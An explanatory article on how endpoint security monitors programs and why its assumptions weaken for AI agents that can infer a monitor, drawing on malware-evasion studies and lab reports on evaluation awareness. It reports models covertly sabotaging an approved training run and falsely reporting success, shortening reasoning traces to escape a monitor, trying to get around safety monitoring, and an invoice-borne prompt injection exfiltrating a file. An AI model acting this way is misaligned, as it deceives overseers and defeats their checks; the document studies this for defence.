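# Endpoint security when the monitored process can reason about its monitor

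## How does endpoint security watch a program, and what does it take for granted?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on a computer, searches the records for signs of attack, and can block a program or cut the machine off from the network. The endpoint is the computer being monitored, whether a laptop, workstation or server. Most large organisations run EDR, and a few vendors dominate the market. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) puts the combined share of six leading vendors, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, at 57.7 per cent of enterprise sales.

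Engineers designed these products to watch programs that could not detect a monitor, or could do so only through checks their developers had written in advance. Many endpoints now also run AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. An agent reads a lot about the machine it works on and may infer that a monitor is present. How much this matters depends on the assumptions built into EDR, which are easiest to see in how it handles a harmless event.

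### One file write, from sensor to response

Suppose an accountant runs a short Python script that saves a file named totals.csv in a Documents folder. The EDR product's sensor on the machine records the write. Records of events such as process starts, file writes, network connections and logins are called telemetry. Microsoft's *DeviceFileEvents*, the reference page for the table where Defender stores file events, lists 53 columns. For the accountant's script, they would hold the time, the device, the file's name, folder and size, and usually a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. Twenty-five of the columns describe the process that wrote the file: the name, folder and hash of its program file (here python.exe), the command line that started it, its account and privileges, and the parent process that launched it.

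No column records the reason for the write. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this gap among the main obstacles to watching agents with EDR. The record is also incomplete: Microsoft says Defender is unsuitable for logging every operation on a machine, and its sensor throttles repeats of identical events to avoid flooding the logs. The hash can be missing too, for instance when another process has locked the file.

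The sensor sends its telemetry to the vendor's cloud service. Microsoft explains that detectors there compare it with known threats and patterns of suspicious behaviour, using data from millions of other machines, while the sensor runs some lighter checks locally. Nothing about totals.csv matches, but the service keeps the record for six months, so an analyst who learns in July of a break-in can look back at what the machine was doing in February.

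If the script had gone on to encrypt every document in the folder, a detector would probably have raised an alert. The product groups alerts that share a technique or an apparent attacker into one incident. A human analyst then opens the incident, traces the chain of processes back to its origin and decides what to do, which is usually to stop the process, isolate the machine or lock the account. Increasingly, the product takes these steps automatically. Prinos and Brush ran into this when they tested an automated penetration tester, a program that attacks a network with its owner's permission, on an eight-machine laboratory running Microsoft's Defender XDR. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs had raised the machines' risk scores. Defender's response engine locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tester's actions so quickly that several consecutive runs produced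 almost no data. Customers can adjust the level of automation, but they cannot inspect the logic behind a given decision.

Analysts have reason to want the help. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres where staff faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or roughly two to thirteen a day, were connected to real attacks. The study counted network alerts, and the ratio may well be better for endpoint alerts, but false positives (harmless cases that a detector flags) also shape how people run EDR. Microsoft advises starting each new blocking policy in an audit mode that only records what it would have stopped, watching the false alarms for 30 days, and adding exceptions for the business's own software before letting the policy block anything.

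On Windows, vendors have traditionally put part of the sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Channel Dive, a trade publication, gives three reasons: a kernel component can observe the whole system, it runs fast, and the operating system can notify it of a new process early enough to stop that process from doing anything. Ordinary programs run in user mode, with far fewer powers, and cannot easily interfere with a component in the kernel. The risk of this design became obvious in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed more than eight million Windows machines.

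Microsoft has since been moving security products out of the kernel. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised a platform on which they could run in user mode "just as apps do". *What's next* (2026) announced the platform's general availability on Windows 11 that November, but with the more modest aim of reducing reliance on kernel components. Before the release, Windows specialists told Channel Dive they worried that a user-mode monitor would run at the same privilege level as the software it watches and would learn of a short-lived process too late. A representative of ESET, one of the vendors involved, expected a hybrid in which some parts stay in the kernel, which also seems the most likely reading of Microsoft's wording.

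### Signatures, behavioural rules and baselines

A detector can recognise trouble in three ways, and each comes from a different period of computer security.

Signatures came with the antivirus scanners of the late 1980s. A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies known software, such as a string of bytes from a virus or the hash of a whole file. Once a laboratory has analysed one copy of a piece of malware, every customer's scanner can recognise other copies with little computation and few false alarms. The method does not help against a file that no laboratory has seen.

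Behavioural rules fire on a specified action or sequence of actions, whichever program performs it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives two standard examples: a document editor that starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and a process that injects code into another process. Such rules work without identifying the malware, but someone has to think of each one, and coverage is patchy. EDR was a partial defence well before it was used to monitor AI agents. Prinos and Brush report one analysis in which the rule sets of three vendors covered roughly half of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They also cite a test of eleven commercial products against four realistic attack scenarios, in which most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks.

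Behavioural baselines detect intrusions without a list of attacks. Dorothy Denning set out the idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), hypothesising that anyone who exploits a weakness in a system has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal the break-in. The model relies on audit records of what subjects (users, and processes acting for them) do to objects (files, programs, devices). From these records it builds profiles, which are statistical summaries of how a given subject normally uses a given object, and it reports an anomaly when new activity departs too far from the profile. The model has lasted because it does not depend on a particular operating system, weakness or kind of intruder.

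Denning's profiles mostly described people, and people change their habits. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs. They studied only privileged system programs, partly because these do the most damage and their behavior is narrow and stable. For each program, they recorded its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or start another process. They then slid a short window along the recording and noted which calls followed which, and at what distance.

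Their example shows how simple the method is. A program's normal run consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The monitor pairs each call with each of the next three. In a later run, open replaces the second mmap, which produces four pairs that never occurred at those distances in the normal run. A trace of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, which is 18 when L is 8 and k is 3, so the mismatch rate is 4 out of 18, or 22 per cent.

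The main trial used sendmail, a program that delivers email. To build the baseline, Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 artificial messages chosen to cover as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six, only about 1,500 distinct pairs. New patterns almost stopped appearing after the first 3,000 calls. Other common programs, checked against the sendmail baseline, mismatched on about 5 to 32 per cent of sequences, so the baseline captured something specific to sendmail. Successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program also caused mismatches, but at lower rates of between 0.3 and 5.3 per cent with a window of eleven.

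In the same results, a forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes send a message back and forth forever, scored 2.3 per cent. That was higher than several of the successful intrusions, although a forwarding loop is a nuisance rather than an attack. The method measures novelty, so it catches harmful behaviour only when that behaviour is also new. The paper acknowledges that an intruder using someone else's account, or an attack that leaves the sequence of calls normal, would almost certainly escape detection. It also explains why programs were expected to behave consistently. Most run the same unchanging code every time, and the points at which that code calls on the operating system are fixed.

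### What an AI agent looks like on an endpoint

Canale and Soulis define an agent by three properties. It has access to a language model, over the network or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on the environment, such as a shell, the file system or a browser. The program that connects the model to the tools is called the harness. It is ordinary software stored as a file on disk, and may be a commercial coding assistant or a script of a few dozen lines.

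When the accountant asks an agent for the totals instead of running the script, the harness sends the request to a model, usually on the provider's servers. The model returns text that specifies a tool call, here a shell command that runs a Python script. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python writes totals.csv. The harness sends the result back to the model, which returns either another tool call or a statement that it has finished.

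This leaves a chain of processes (harness, shell, Python), a file write, and an encrypted connection to a remote service on the endpoint, but the action was chosen elsewhere. If the accountant had typed the earlier command into a shell, the record of the file write could be the same except for times and process numbers, because it names only the process and its parent. To find the harness, an analyst would need the separate record of the shell's start.

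The harness itself may not stand out either. Canale and Soulis point out that many commercial agents run inside legitimate programs signed by their publishers, such as a code editor's extension host or a general-purpose interpreter, and act with the privileges of the user who runs them. The structure of their activity is no more distinctive, because for any agent one can construct what Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin, which is the same program with the same shell and pattern of connections, but connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that uses only the structure of processes and connections must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

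To measure this, the researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times on one Windows workstation. Two rules based only on structure flagged every twin. A detector that also checked which remote service the process was connecting to flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. The researchers acknowledge that the test was small and that a detector trained on finer timing patterns might do better. But the problem the twins expose does not depend on the sample, because structure shows only that a program is connected to something and runs commands, which is also true of much of the software on a developer's laptop.

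Some agents run their model on the monitored machine, where the sensor can record the model's process. The sensor's records still cover system events and not the reasons for them. Other agents run entirely in a provider's cloud and leave no trace on the laptop.

Vendors have started to add a second source of information. Microsoft reports that Defender can now discover more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS, along with settings such as whether the agent approves its own actions automatically. Microsoft says Defender can also inspect what passes through the harness at three points in the loop: the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. These checks are meant to catch prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The feature became generally available on Windows in November 2026,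 and Microsoft's *defender news* lists Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI, OpenClaw and the ChatGPT desktop application among the agents it supports. Microsoft warns that OpenClaw, a runtime that users host themselves, inherits the trust and the risk of the machine and of the identities it can use.

These checks use hooks, which are points in the loop where the harness passes information to an outside tool. The checks supplement ordinary process monitoring and work only on agents whose makers provide hooks.

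### Fixed programs, written checks and adaptive processes

The accountant's script has no representation of its monitor, so it writes totals.csv whether or not an EDR product is running. Most software, including a great deal of malware, also behaves the same way when it is monitored as when it isn't. A defender can learn what such a program does by running it and observing it.

Some malware checks for signs that it is being observed and behaves differently when it finds them. Its author did the reasoning beforehand and wrote the checks into the code, where an analyst can in principle find and list them. The program has no response to a sign that its author did not foresee.

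An adaptive process chooses its actions partly according to what it believes about its monitor. An AI agent can do this even if nobody wrote code to check for one. A model that receives a message such as "blocked by security policy" may conclude that something is watching the machine and take that into account in its next step. What it concludes depends on the model and the text in its context, so an analyst who inspected the harness would find no list of checks, and the same harness might behave differently with another model.

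An agent that can infer the presence of a monitor might carry on as before, stop and ask its user, or look for another way to finish the task. Only the last of these need concern a defender. Human intruders have always reasoned about monitors, and EDR vendors know that the person controlling a piece of malware may have studied their product. But that person is outside the machine and has to act through software and connections that the sensor can record. With an agent, the reasoning belongs to the watched software itself, even when the computation happens on a distant server, and the organisation has often approved the connection to that server.

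### Five assumptions

Endpoint security rests on a handful of assumptions that vendors seldom spell out, because for ordinary malware they were mostly true.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Why it was sensible for ordinary malware |
|---|---|---|
| The file identifies the threat | Signatures and hashes | What malware can do is in its code, and the same file tends to turn up on many machines |
| Harmful activity is unusual | Baselines, and many behavioural rules | Programs with fixed code repeat a narrow routine, and a break-in usually disturbs it |
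| The attacker is someone other than the process | Incidents grouped by attacker; isolation of machines and accounts | Malware has no aims of its own, so cutting off the person who steers it removes the danger |
| The records are independent of the process | Sensors in the kernel | A program in user mode cannot easily change what the kernel reports about it |
| Behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use | Trial runs in isolated environments; audit periods before blocking | The same code runs in both places, usually with no means of telling them apart |

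People in the field always accepted that these assumptions had exceptions. EDR exists largely because identifying files was no longer enough. Channel Dive's interviewees mention ransomware groups that already use tools to disable EDR, so the independence of the records is in doubt even without AI. Malware with checks written into it was an exception to the assumption about tests from the start. The assumptions still worked well enough as approximations because the exceptions were specific and vendors could deal with each one as it was discovered.

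They also depend on each other more than the table suggests. A baseline is useful only if the records behind it are sound and the period when they were collected resembles the period when the baseline is used. The sendmail experiment relied on both conditions. Forrest and colleagues took their records from a tracing tool outside sendmail and used 112 invented messages in place of real mail, though they noted that they would like to repeat the work on a mail server in regular use. They worried that the invented messages might leave out some legitimate variation, but they did not need to worry that sendmail would recognise the messages as a test.

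## Do programs change what they do when they are watched?

Some malware behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, which researchers call a split personality. When a security laboratory receives a suspicious file, it usually runs the file in an analysis environment, an isolated machine that records what the program does. The machine is often virtual, meaning that software imitates the hardware. These environments differ slightly from ordinary computers, and some malware checks for the differences. If it finds one, it exits, waits or does something harmless, and the laboratory may classify the file as safe.

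### How common is evasive malware?

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, ran 183,340 Windows programs, most of them malware, under a tool that recognised 53 publicly documented evasive techniques and neutralised each one it found, so that the program would keep running and reveal any others. More than 40 per cent of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one technique, compared with about 30 per cent in 2016. Samples used two on average, and a few used more than ten.

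These figures need careful interpretation because four of the techniques were also common, for ordinary reasons, in the harmless programs the study included for comparison. Finding a technique in a program doesn't show that the program would have behaved differently without an observer. On the other hand, the tool may have missed some techniques, since it could count only those already documented.

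Over the same period, attempts to avoid virtual machines became less common. Maffia and colleagues think this is probably because companies now run so many of their servers on virtual machines that malware which avoided them would miss its targets. Malware authors benefit from checking for a sign of observation only if that sign is rare on the machines they want to attack.

Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) describes a report by the security vendor Picus, which analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025 and sorted about 15.5 million actions by technique. Evasion of analysis environments ranked fourth. Picus also recorded a 38 per cent fall in the encryption of victims' data, and interprets the two trends as a move from quick disruption to staying unnoticed. The ranking suggests that evasion is still widespread,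 but it doesn't give the share of malware that would behave differently under analysis.

### Comparing the same program in different places

Finding that share requires running the same file with and without an observer. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) came close to this. The researchers ran each sample in three established analysis systems, which used different kinds of virtual or emulated hardware, and on a physical machine with no monitoring software inside it. They reconstructed the malware's activity on the physical machine from outside, by comparing the disk before and after each run and capturing the network traffic. They also ran a program that only waits, and subtracted whatever the operating system did during that run.

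The comparison had to allow for harmless differences, such as randomly generated file names. Kirat and colleagues therefore described each run as a hierarchy, with the type of object affected (such as a file or network address) at the top, followed by its name, the operation performed on it and the details of that operation. At each level they divided the number of matching entries by the number of distinct entries across both runs, then averaged the results. Two runs that each create one randomly named file still match at the top level.

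One minus this average gives a distance between two runs, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances between the physical machine and each of the three analysis systems, the sample's deviation score is

D = √((d₁² + d₂² + d₃²) / 3).

The researchers chose a threshold using 111 samples they had confirmed by hand as evasive and 119 they had confirmed as non-evasive. At a threshold of 0.84, they flagged none of the non-evasive samples but only 40.2 per cent of the evasive ones. The formula helps to explain the low detection rate, because a sample that did nothing in two of the analysis systems and behaved in the third exactly as it did on the physical machine would score √(2/3), or about 0.82, and would pass as non-evasive.

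Kirat and colleagues then applied the method to 110,005 samples collected over four months from July 2013. It flagged 5,835 of them, or 5.3 per cent. The clearest cases of changed behaviour were the 2,530 flagged samples that made lasting changes on the physical machine but none in any of the three analysis systems.

The 5.3 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the prevalence of evasion in 2013. The researchers had selected the samples partly by how active each one was in one of the analysis systems, and they had no independent labels for the large set. Their threshold had missed three in five of the known cases, so the set probably contained well over 5,835 evasive samples. Malware that also stayed quiet on the physical machine would not be counted.

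### Variation without an observer

Programs also behave differently on different machines for reasons unrelated to monitoring, as Kirat and colleagues knew. A component may be missing, or a remote server may respond to one machine but not another. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured this variation on real computers, using 7.6 million execution records that an antivirus product had collected from 5.4 million Windows machines during 2018. The machines' owners had started the programs themselves, before anyone knew which were malicious. A year later, the researchers used the verdicts of many antivirus engines to label 2,424 of the programs as malware, 22,443 as benign and 1,621 as potentially unwanted. Each program had run on at least ten machines.

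For each program, the researchers counted the actions in every run and measured the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which keeps a few unusual runs from dominating the result. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for benign programs. For file creation alone, it was about 34 for malware and fewer than 2 for benign programs.

Avllazagaj and colleagues list evasion among the likely causes of the difference, but most of their case studies point to other causes. The Ramnit worm takes extra steps only when it runs on one version of Windows without administrator rights. A program that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers stopped creating several of its usual files on every machine after 18 January 2018. Other samples changed when the servers they depended on changed. Every record also came from a machine running the same vendor's antivirus product, so the study has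 no unwatched runs for comparison.

Malware's behavior varies a great deal, and some malware changes its behavior because it has detected an observer. To show that a monitor caused a change, a researcher must change only the monitor. This is hard with malware and, in some respects, harder with AI agents.

### Three claims about agents

Suppose the accountant's agent runs a command, receives the message "blocked by security policy", and then produces totals.csv in some other way. It may have treated the message like any other error. It may have inferred that something was monitoring the machine and switched to a tool it thought the policy allowed. Or it may have looked for a method it expected the monitor to miss. The sensor's records could be much the same in all three cases.

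The claim that AI models "know when they are being watched" can mean that a model represents an observer, that it acts differently as a result, or that it does so to avoid detection. Each meaning needs different evidence. Laboratories have published a good deal on representation, less on changed behaviour, and only scattered cases of concealment.

Most of this evidence also concerns observers other than an EDR product. Laboratories study whether a model recognises a test, a grader (the program or person that scores its work) or a monitor that reads its reasoning. An agent that notices a grader might also notice a security sensor, but that is an inference, and the cues for each are different.

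### Models often recognise tests

Models write about their observers, so there is no longer much doubt that they represent them. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, told safety researchers it would prefer "if we were just honest about what's happening". Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having a second model search the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an action, for signs of that recognition.

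The rates depend heavily on the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with that model in September, gives figures from two sources. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put a near-final version of Astra through six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had newer models write that turn while another model simulated the tools.

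| Setting | Model | Runs with written evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding tasks | Several earlier models | 0.76% |

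The low figure for the original tasks suggests that models seldom mention tests during real work. Astra's higher rate in the simulation could mean that it noticed something artificial, or that it mentions testing more readily than the earlier models did. OpenAI puts more weight on another check, in which a model was shown pairs of one real and one simulated run and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

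Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, traced how awareness of being tested developed during part of the training of o3, an earlier reasoning model. This part used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The tasks were meant to improve the model's capabilities, and none tested its alignment, meaning roughly whether it does what its developers intend. Even so, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

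Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is given. Metagaming rose on capability tests as well as alignment tests. It also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. A more plausible explanation is that thinking about how a task is scored helps a model score well.

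Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model showed no awareness of its actual environment in any of the confirmed cases.

### Awareness that a model does not write down

All these rates come from counting words in a reasoning trace. A model might represent an observer without mentioning one, and there are several reasons to think the count misses such cases.

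During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya discovered only through extensive manual review. The model also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything connected with safety testing. A search for the word "test" would have missed much of this vocabulary.

Training can also stop a model from writing about its grader without removing the thinking behind what it wrote. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs between the end of capability training and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya said they could not yet tell which.

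Laboratories try not to reward or punish the content of reasoning traces, because a model that loses reward for what it writes may learn to leave it out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that a fraction of the company's training runs nonetheless used the traces by accident, which it attributes to several misconfigurations.

Newer models also appear to have more control over what they write in their traces. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Astra's traces are also often shorter than its predecessor's, and more of them are empty or nearly so. If such a model doesn't mention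 an observer, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one than it would have been a year earlier.

Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, offers a way around the problem. Researchers can search a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it produces as it processes text, for a pattern that is present when the text is obviously a test and absent otherwise. They can then check for that pattern in runs where the trace doesn't mention testing. They can also weaken the pattern and rerun the same case. If the model then behaves differently, the pattern was probably influencing its behaviour. Because the prompt and tools stay the same, this comes closer to isolating the observer's effect than comparing two different environments does.

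In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers in April 2026, Anthropic used both methods to study evaluation awareness. It also searched training transcripts for unspoken awareness of a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, not always verbalized. Interpretability analyses also indicated that Mythos 5 sometimes internally represented a reckless action as a transgression while carrying it out.

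These methods also have weaknesses. A pattern that seems to represent "this is a test" may partly represent something that often accompanies tests, such as stilted prose or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Weakening the pattern may disrupt other parts of the computation. If researchers find no such pattern, the model may still represent the observer in a form they did not look for.

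### When awareness changes behaviour

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. Staff had noticed that the model's replies and code comments contained notes addressed to "the reviewer", even when the task didn't mention one. Some of its training tasks did include a reviewer, and the model had evidently carried the habit over to the rest. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic treated both behaviors as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. It went back to a version of the model from before the habit appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

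Here the model had clearly changed its output to suit an observer, who in many cases was imaginary. It did nothing to hide from the reviewer, though. It addressed its notes to the reviewer, and they were conspicuous enough for staff to find.

A model can also become more obedient when it believes it is being watched. In one of the o3 tests, the instructions forbade using code for intermediate calculations. In its reasoning trace, the model first considered that nobody might be able to check, then wrote "they will see I executed code", and decided to follow the instruction. This is a single transcript from a version of the model that had not yet had any safety training, but the pattern is familiar from human workplaces. The accountant's agent might likewise avoid a forbidden command because it expects the security team to read the logs.

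More often the effect is unclear. In many of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's alignment tests, metagaming increased while the rate of misaligned actions stayed about the same or rose. Some of the metagaming also depended on what the model stood to gain. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common during training when OpenAI told the model that a high score would block its deployment, but not when OpenAI told it that a low score would.

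In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 per cent after OpenAI removed the runs in which either model mentioned that it might be in a test. It should have shrunk if Astra behaved better only when it suspected a test, so suspicion that the models wrote down doesn't explain the improvement. This comparison can't rule out an effect from suspicion they left unwritten.

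The most direct evidence that a monitor can change a model's behaviour is another result in the Astra card. In one evaluation, OpenAI found that telling Astra about a monitor of its reasoning could lead it to shorten its traces disproportionately. Occasionally this was enough for it to escape a monitor that was given only the traces. Because the information about the monitor made the difference, this is a controlled comparison of the kind that the malware studies could only approximate. The experiment doesn't show why the traces became shorter, though. A model might write less because it wants to hide something, or because mention of a monitor resembles the many training prompts that ask for brevity.

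OpenAI tries to measure why a model acted as it did. It uses a second model to judge from the trace whether reasoning about oversight came before the behaviour and seems to have led to it, in a way that would undermine the test. OpenAI cautions that this judgement does not establish causation. It relies on the trace to explain why the model acted, and the evidence on unwritten awareness gives some reason to doubt that explanation.

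Models can also be wrong about who is watching or whether anything real is at stake. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models' instructions had described the environment as simulated, and the company's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that they had reached the real internet. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises, the model frequently considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. The institute has not yet established how much this influenced the model's behaviour.

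### Acting to avoid detection

Evidence that models change their behaviour to escape notice is much thinner, and nearly all of it comes from simulations. The clearest example is in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), which placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research project where it had objected to a planned training run and the project lead had overruled it. In its trace, the model noted that cancelling the run would alert the team and concluded that it should "intervene subtly". It then secretly altered the run so that the run would finish normally without doing what the team had approved, and reported a routine success. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked a series of precise questions, and later wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection."

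A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of its motive, since models can produce plausible accounts of almost anything. Here, though, the reasoning trace shows that before acting, the model considered who would notice, and what it did next fits that reasoning. Nobody had told it to conceal anything.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 runs and openly in 8. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, intervened covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Many of those ten openly overrode the team's decision. These results can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers had refined the scenario by trying it on a few of them, including Gemini, until it produced interesting behavior.

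In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It intervened covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference means very little. Gemini may have been playing a part in what it took to be a story, which would make the result less worrying, but the runs in which it stated no suspicion don't particularly support that reading.

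Some signs of concealment have appeared outside these deliberately constructed scenarios. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic documents instances of the model covering up wrongdoing, one of which involved a way around a permission restriction. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the day the model was released in April, mentions that earlier versions of the model actively obfuscated in rare cases. The company attributes the misconduct it has seen to the pursuit of difficult tasks and does not believe that Mythos Preview has dangerous, coherent goals of its own.

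Training seems to have a large effect on whether a model tries to evade monitoring. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could cheat or already had. In simulations, the resulting model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree in Anthropic's simulated security exercises. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can also lead it to try to escape monitoring, but it doesn't show how often released models do this.

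OpenAI distinguishes what Astra can do from what it tends to do. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without a specialised monitor noticing, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Without such instructions, OpenAI's monitor flagged it for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, or 0.063 per cent. That category includes disabling monitoring systems and disguising actions to get past security controls, but also misbehaviour that involves no concealment, such as deleting data without permission. OpenAI saw no case where an action appeared to belong to a broader misaligned plan. These figures count only what the monitor caught, so they would not include actions the model concealed well.

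According to Forkast, the UK AI Security Institute saw evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, anticipated how testers might monitor it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in security evaluations.

AI control research designs safeguards for models that may be untrustworthy. It assumes that a model may be adversarial and may know how it is monitored, which is a planning assumption rather than a finding about deployed models. Anthropic's risk assessments allow for a similar possibility by estimating separately how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed. The April update considers a model so concerned about getting caught that it does nothing noticeable for many months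 after its release. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that any model up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, could have followed such a strategy without some earlier failure revealing it. It gives that track record less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

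## What can a signature say about an agent?

A scanner can compare a file with a list of signatures without running it, so a program can't defeat the scan by behaving differently under observation, as evasive malware does in test runs. But the scanner examines only the file, and much of what determines an AI agent's actions is outside it.

### Matching by hash and by pattern

The simplest signature is a hash. The scanner computes one for each file, using a function such as SHA-256, and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. Canale and Soulis used a hash to check their own experiment. Their scoring script combined test runs only if the detector's program file had the same hash in all of them.

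Any change to a file alters its hash, so vendors also match patterns. A pattern is a sequence of bytes or text that appears in every known copy of a piece of malware and, ideally, in no legitimate software. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a toy virus whose first line is always 1234567. A command that checks the first line before running a program would stop every copy, but it would miss a version that began with 123456.

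Both methods assume that harmfulness is a property of the file. If one copy of a ransomware program encrypts its victim's documents, other copies will probably do the same. There were always exceptions, because intruders also use the shells and scripting tools that come with an operating system, and a vendor can't put those on a list of malware without disabling its customers' computers. But malware authors usually had to put their harmful instructions in a file to get them onto a victim's machine, and the scanner could look for them there.

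### One harness, two jobs

Suppose the accountant's agent adds up some expenses in the morning and writes the totals to totals.csv. In the afternoon it reads a supplier's invoice that contains a prompt injection, and sends totals.csv to an address given in the invoice.

The harness is the same file both times, so its hash and any patterns in it are the same, and the publisher's digital signature is equally valid. (A digital signature is different from a detection signature. It lets Windows verify who published a file and that nobody has altered it since.) Canale and Soulis similarly point out that a valid signature on a program that hosts a commercial agent identifies the program's publisher, but not what the program is doing.

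The agent's actions depend on the harness h, the model m and the context c, which includes the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the agent has read. A file scan of the harness computes a function s(h), so it must return the same answer for a morning run with context c₁ and an afternoon run of the same harness with context c₂. If one run is harmful and the other isn't, the scan is wrong about one of them. The provider can also replace the model on its own servers without changing anything on the laptop.

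Scanning the context as well would not solve the problem. The invoice is a file that an antivirus product may open, but it contains ordinary text rather than malicious code. Other parts of the context, such as a typed request or a web page, may never exist as separate files. The hooks that Defender uses can pass some of this material to a security product, but judging prompts and tool calls is a different method from matching files against signatures.

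Agents also write their own programs. If the agent writes a new Python script to add up the expenses, the script's hash probably won't be on a list of malware or of trusted software. A policy that blocked every unknown script would block much of the agent's ordinary work.

None of this requires the agent to know that a monitor exists. In the afternoon it follows what it thinks is an instruction, and the harness would pass a hash check no matter what the model believed about antivirus software.

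Reasoning about the monitor matters mainly after a scanner has blocked something. Fixed malware stays blocked until someone releases a new version, but an agent that finds its script in quarantine can write another for the same job within seconds. The agent may be treating the block as an ordinary error, or it may have inferred what triggered the scanner. How often agents reason this way about file scanners is uncertain, because laboratories have mostly tested other kinds of monitor.

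### Why no scanner can recognise every virus

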